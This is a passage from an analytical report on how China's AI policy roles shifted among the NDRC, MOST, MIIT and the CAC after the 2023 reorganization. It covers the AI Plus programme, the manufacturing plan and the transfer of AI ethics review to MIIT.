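Before 2023 the NDRC's main role in AI policy was building computing infrastructure. Sheehan reports that ChatGPT led China's top leaders to reconsider the balance between controlling technology companies and helping them grow, and that they apparently gave the NDRC the job of coordinating AI policy across the ministries. The government never announced this new role. In one account Sheehan has heard, an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group from several agencies, but he could not confirm it. He adds that it is unclear how the coordination works or how effective it is.

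Some circumstantial evidence supports the account. Singer and Sheehan connect the NDRC's rise to a procedure for checking how new regulations would affect the economy and business confidence. Sheehan was also told that the NDRC oversees the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China launched in 2025 as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The State Council put the NDRC in charge of carrying out AI Plus, its programme for spreading AI through the economy.

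The signatures are less helpful as evidence of the NDRC's role. Sheehan notes that the NDRC has been the second signatory on key regulations since mid-2023. It was second on the generative AI and human-like interaction measures, but it did not sign the labelling measures. A coordinator need not sign every rule it has discussed, but the missing signature makes it hard to treat signatures as a record of coordination. Sheehan also wrote or co-wrote both of the main English accounts of the NDRC's role, so neither independently confirms the other.

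The NDRC leads more visibly in promoting AI. Xinhua reported that at a press conference on 3 November 2026, the NDRC promised detailed plans for key industries, more sites for testing AI in factories, energy, transport and medicine, and projects to use AI in mining and disaster relief. No comparable public evidence shows the NDRC deciding what the CAC puts in its rules.

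## The 2023 reorganization and what became of the office

In March 2023, a month before the CAC published its draft on generative AI, the Communist Party and the State Council announced a reorganization that took several duties from MOST and made it the office of a new Party commission. Xiao Jie, secretary-general of the State Council, told the national legislature that China had to concentrate its scientific effort on key technologies because of international competition and foreign attempts to contain it. The reorganization was not about who should regulate AI. The plan does not mention AI in its passages on MOST, and it gives the CAC no new duties.

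### What MOST kept and what it lost

MOST remained a State Council ministry. It kept responsibility for basic research, national laboratories, the state's major science and technology projects, technology transfer, research integrity, international cooperation, scientific talent and the national science prizes. The plan also strengthened its role in strategic planning, coordination and checking that other bodies carry out policy. The duties it lost went to at least six other ministries and commissions.

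| Duty that left MOST | New home |
|---|---|
| Plans and policies for developing high technology and turning it into industry | MIIT |
| Guidance of national high-tech zones, innovation demonstration zones and other science parks | MIIT |
| Science services, technology markets and intermediaries | MIIT |
| Science policy for farming and rural areas | Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs |
| Science policy for social development | NDRC, Ministry of Ecology and Environment, National Health Commission and others |
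| Recruitment of foreign experts | Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security |

For AI, MOST's most important loss was high-tech industrial policy, which had been part of its work under the 2017 Plan. MIIT took over responsibility for turning new technology into industry. It had been working from its own AI plan since 2017, so the change gave it clearer authority over work it was already doing.

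MOST also lost some control over research money, which had been its main tool. Xiao told the legislature that MOST would no longer take part in reviewing or managing individual research projects. Specialised agencies would do that, while MOST supervised the agencies, checked on progress and evaluated the results. Four of MOST's centres also moved out, two of them to the National Natural Science Foundation, which MOST still manages. MOST could therefore still help decide which problems the state should fund research on, but it had much less say over which laboratory or company received a grant.

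The 2023 reorganization was MOST's third in six years, according to Caixin's *Why China Is Restructuring Its Science and Tech Ministry* (2023). The CAC also lost duties. Its Party office had been responsible for planning "Digital China", promoting smart cities and coordinating the sharing of important national data. Those tasks went to a new National Data Administration under the NDRC. The new body's first director came from the CAC, and Sheehan suggests that this may have been a political compromise.

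The transfers took months. Trivium China's *MoSTly done* (2023) reported that the Party and the State Council released detailed changes to MIIT and four other central bodies in October 2023. MIIT later set up a High-Tech Department, previously part of MOST, according to China Policy's *industry ministry sets up high-tech department for future industries*. MIIT replaced the department's divisions for fields such as information technology, materials and advanced manufacturing with new ones for "future industries" and critical technologies.

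This department handled information technology, so it may have staffed the Promotion Office, but no available source confirms this. The department's move to MIIT therefore does not show that the office or its staff moved there.

### A Party commission with MOST as its office

The new Party body is the Central Science and Technology Commission. It considers major strategies and policies, chooses the country's strategic research tasks and major projects, plans the network of national laboratories and coordinates civilian and military research. MOST as a whole serves as its office, so the same staff run the ministry and prepare the commission's work.

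Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, chairs the commission, though Asia Society's *Beijing's Tech Restructuring Signals Enhanced Competition With the United States* had predicted that Xi Jinping would. The commission first met in July 2023, but the public did not learn that Ding led it until June 2024, according to Wikipedia's *Central Science and Technology Commission*. Yin Hejun, the minister of science and technology, directs the commission's office.

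Sheehan compares this arrangement to the CAC's role as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Xi used to chair that commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now does. Both MOST and the CAC can therefore bring matters to a senior Party leader through a commission and present their work as carrying out the Party's decisions.

The CAC's powers over companies come from the State Council and several laws, and its Party role only adds political weight to them. MOST gained a similar political position in 2023, which gave it a larger role in deciding what China should research but changed little about its authority over AI products. It gained no power to license a chatbot or fine a company that runs one.

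### The Promotion Office after March 2023

The reform plan abolished four leading groups, including the one that coordinated the 2017 Plan and ranked above the Promotion Office. The new commission took over that group's general area, reforming the science system and building a national innovation system. The reform plan does not specify who should supervise the 2017 Plan instead.

According to CSET's English text of the *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*, the four groups and their offices closed together. The Promotion Office does not appear to have been among these offices, as it was part of MOST and not the leading group's secretariat. The plan does not mention it.

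There is no known notice that the office was abolished, transferred or renamed, and no known Chinese-language mention of its work after March 2023. Its latest well-documented event is a work conference in February 2019. This does not establish that the office has closed, because it left few public traces even in its early years, and an office inside a ministry can continue or stop meeting without any announcement.

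The 2017 Plan remained in place after the reorganization. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of MOST, told a forum in Beijing that the State Council had carried out a series of effective policies under the plan, whose goals run to 2030. The job the government created the Promotion Office to do therefore still exists, at least formally, but it is unclear whether the office still does it.

### Who leads AI policy now

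The State Council issued AI Plus in August 2025. CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* describes the programme as covering virtually every industry and part of society from 2025 to 2035. The State Council chose MOST to carry out the 2017 Plan, but it chose the NDRC for AI Plus. This choice is stronger evidence of a change than the NDRC's informal role in coordinating regulation, because the government made the choice public.

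The comparison is inexact because AI Plus mainly concerns the use of AI, which suits an economic planning body, while the 2017 Plan also set out a large research programme. By 2025 Chinese companies had models that factories and hospitals could use, so the government had more reason to put an economic planner in charge. But the 2017 Plan also set ambitious goals for industry, and MOST was in charge of those too.

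MIIT leads on AI in manufacturing. It posted the "AI + Manufacturing" plan on 7 January 2026 and issued it jointly with the CAC, the NDRC, the education and commerce ministries, the regulators of state-owned companies and of markets, and the National Data Administration. MOST was not among the eight issuing bodies. The plan's targets for 2027 are three to five general-purpose large models deeply applied in manufacturing, 1,000 advanced industrial AI agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 typical uses that other companies can copy.

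Some of the plan's methods resemble what MOST used to do. It calls for AI laboratories, support for leading companies and sites where firms can test AI applications. It also relies on the national high-tech zones and innovation demonstration zones, both of which MOST guided until 2023, to spread new products. The plan is a national AI policy that draws on several of MOST's former responsibilities, but MOST did not issue it. The ministry may have commented on it in private.

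MIIT now also speaks publicly for this work. At a press conference in August 2026, its vice-minister Xin Guobin said that China had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards and that companies were using AI at every stage from research to maintenance, according to Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026).

MOST's own announcements are about research. In October 2025, Yin promised better "top-level design" for AI in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 (Li, 2025, *China to strengthen the development of AI technologies*). In late September 2026, he outlined the major projects for the same period. *China Unveils Massive '15th Five-Year Plan' Strategy Targeting AI, Quantum Tech* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that they cover AI, chips, quantum technology and "AI scientist" platforms, which are systems that carry out research. Sheehan describes MOST's present role as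 funding major national projects and advising the top leadership on science through the commission.

### Ethics review passes from MOST to MIIT

Ethics review is the clearest case of MOST losing authority over AI to another ministry. MOST first promoted these reviews through soft law, then published draft compulsory measures in April 2023, a month after the reorganization, and the final text that October.

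The notice issuing the measures is dated 7 September 2023 and has ten signatories, with MOST listed first. The others include the education, agriculture and industry ministries, the national academies and the science commission of the Central Military Commission, but not the CAC or the NDRC. According to the notice, the Central Science and Technology Commission had approved the measures. MOST therefore used its new connection to the Party to issue a compulsory rule within six months of the reorganization. Lawyers at Han Kun advised that companies might have to set up their own ethics committees when the measures took effect on 1 December. They said earlier documents on the subject had been mostly general guidance, with few provisions organisations could put into practice.

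The 2023 measures cover science in general, and the government then prepared separate rules for AI. The August 2025 draft, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), lists eleven issuing bodies, beginning with MIIT, the CAC, the NDRC and MOST. Under Article 29, MOST provides "overall guidance" for the supervision of ethics in all of science, while MIIT, with other departments, is responsible for the ethics of AI.

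The draft covers universities, research institutes, companies and other organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks. For example, if a company wanted to develop a system for screening job applicants, the person in charge would apply to the company's ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if the company had no suitable committee. The application would describe the algorithms, data sources and expected users, and include a plan for dealing with risks such as discrimination.

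At least five committee members would meet to consider a project, and they would normally have 30 days to approve it, ask for changes or reject it. They would check approved projects at least once a year. For the riskiest kinds of work, a panel of outside experts would have to review the committee's opinion, and the follow-up checks would take place every six months. Under the draft, MIIT and MOST would draw up the list of such work together, so MOST would still help decide which AI research needs the most scrutiny.

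To avoid duplicating the CAC's work, the draft also lets a project skip the expert review if it already needs a filing or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, provided the approval includes ethical requirements. For a company that makes a public chatbot, the CAC filing could therefore replace the expert stage of the review.

MIIT and nine other departments adopted the final text on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other government departments* (2026), and MIIT announced it on 3 April. Only the draft appeared in 2025, although Sheehan dates the final regulation to that year. The final text had ten issuers, one fewer than the draft. It is unclear whether MOST was among them, or whether the final text kept the draft's division of labour between the two ministries.

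MIIT clearly has the lead, however. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported that reviews under the final text should focus on human well-being, fairness, and whether people can control and trust the technology. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported that MIIT launched a pilot programme for the reviews in May, starting in provinces that have national pilot zones for the use of AI in industry.

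The draft builds on MOST's earlier work, citing the 2023 measures as part of its legal basis and relying on them for rules on committee membership and expert reviews. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) quotes Wei Yiming, an expert who called the final text an "extension, refinement and improvement" of the country's system for ethics in science. MOST created most of that system, but another ministry now applies it to AI.

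### Demotion or a narrower role nearer the top

Western analysts disagreed about how the reorganization affected MOST. CSET described "a weakened Ministry of Science and Technology", while Asia Society expected MOST to become "leaner but more powerful". The argument that MOST was demoted is based on the duties it lost and its absence from later documents, including the CAC's rules on labelling and AI companions and MIIT's manufacturing plan. The main argument for a promotion is the new commission, which brought MOST closer to the Party leadership and left it with the work the leadership cared about most.

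People in China have told Sheehan that the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) is supposed to be "the OSTP of China", a reference to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the American president. Sheehan is unsure how far the comparison holds, because MOST is more directly involved in allocating funds. He also reports that the ministry's role is still changing and that it has taken less part in domestic regulation since 2023.

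In AI policy, the evidence suggests that MOST gained a narrower role nearer the top leadership rather than simply being demoted. The duties it lost in farming, public health and foreign recruitment had little to do with AI, and it kept the national laboratories and major research projects. But it did lose influence over the AI industry, and access to Ding does not make up for that. As an adviser, MOST can persuade the leadership to fund a new line of research, but MIIT and the NDRC decide much of what happens when companies start selling the results.

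It is harder to tell how much influence MOST has gained as an adviser. The commission's discussions are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot see whether its members follow MOST's advice or only use the ministry's staff to carry out decisions they have already made. The approval of the ethics measures is one of the few visible AI-related results of the new arrangement, but MOST had been working on them before the commission existed.

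### MOST's role abroad

MOST has been more prominent in international meetings on AI than in domestic regulation. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a MOST vice-minister and former AI scientist, to Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. For the Paris summit in 2025 it sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice-premier who oversees MIIT. Sheehan suggests that the change may reflect the Paris summit's different emphasis and China's greater interest in it. China's leaders also believed that Britain had invited them at the last minute, whereas France had sent an early invitation at leader level. Sending a more senior politician to Paris is therefore weak evidence that MOST had lost favour.

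MOST also took part in the 2024 government talks on AI between China and the United States. The Chinese account listed the foreign ministry, which led the delegation, followed by MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the office of the Party's foreign affairs commission. The NDRC normally comes before MOST in joint rules, so the order may indicate that MOST had a larger part in these talks than its domestic role would suggest.

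In May 2026 the United States and China announced a new dialogue on AI. Sheehan advised American officials to discuss with the CAC the testing of advanced models, and with MOST the long-term direction of the science. He thought the NDRC would be a logical choice to lead the Chinese delegation, though that is for the Chinese government to decide.

Yin led China's delegation to a G20 meeting of innovation ministers in the United States on 31 August and 1 September 2026, where AI was a main theme. Eastmoney's *科技部部长阴和俊率团赴美国出席2026年二十国集团创新部长级会议* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, chaired the meeting. Chinese officials compare MOST to that office.
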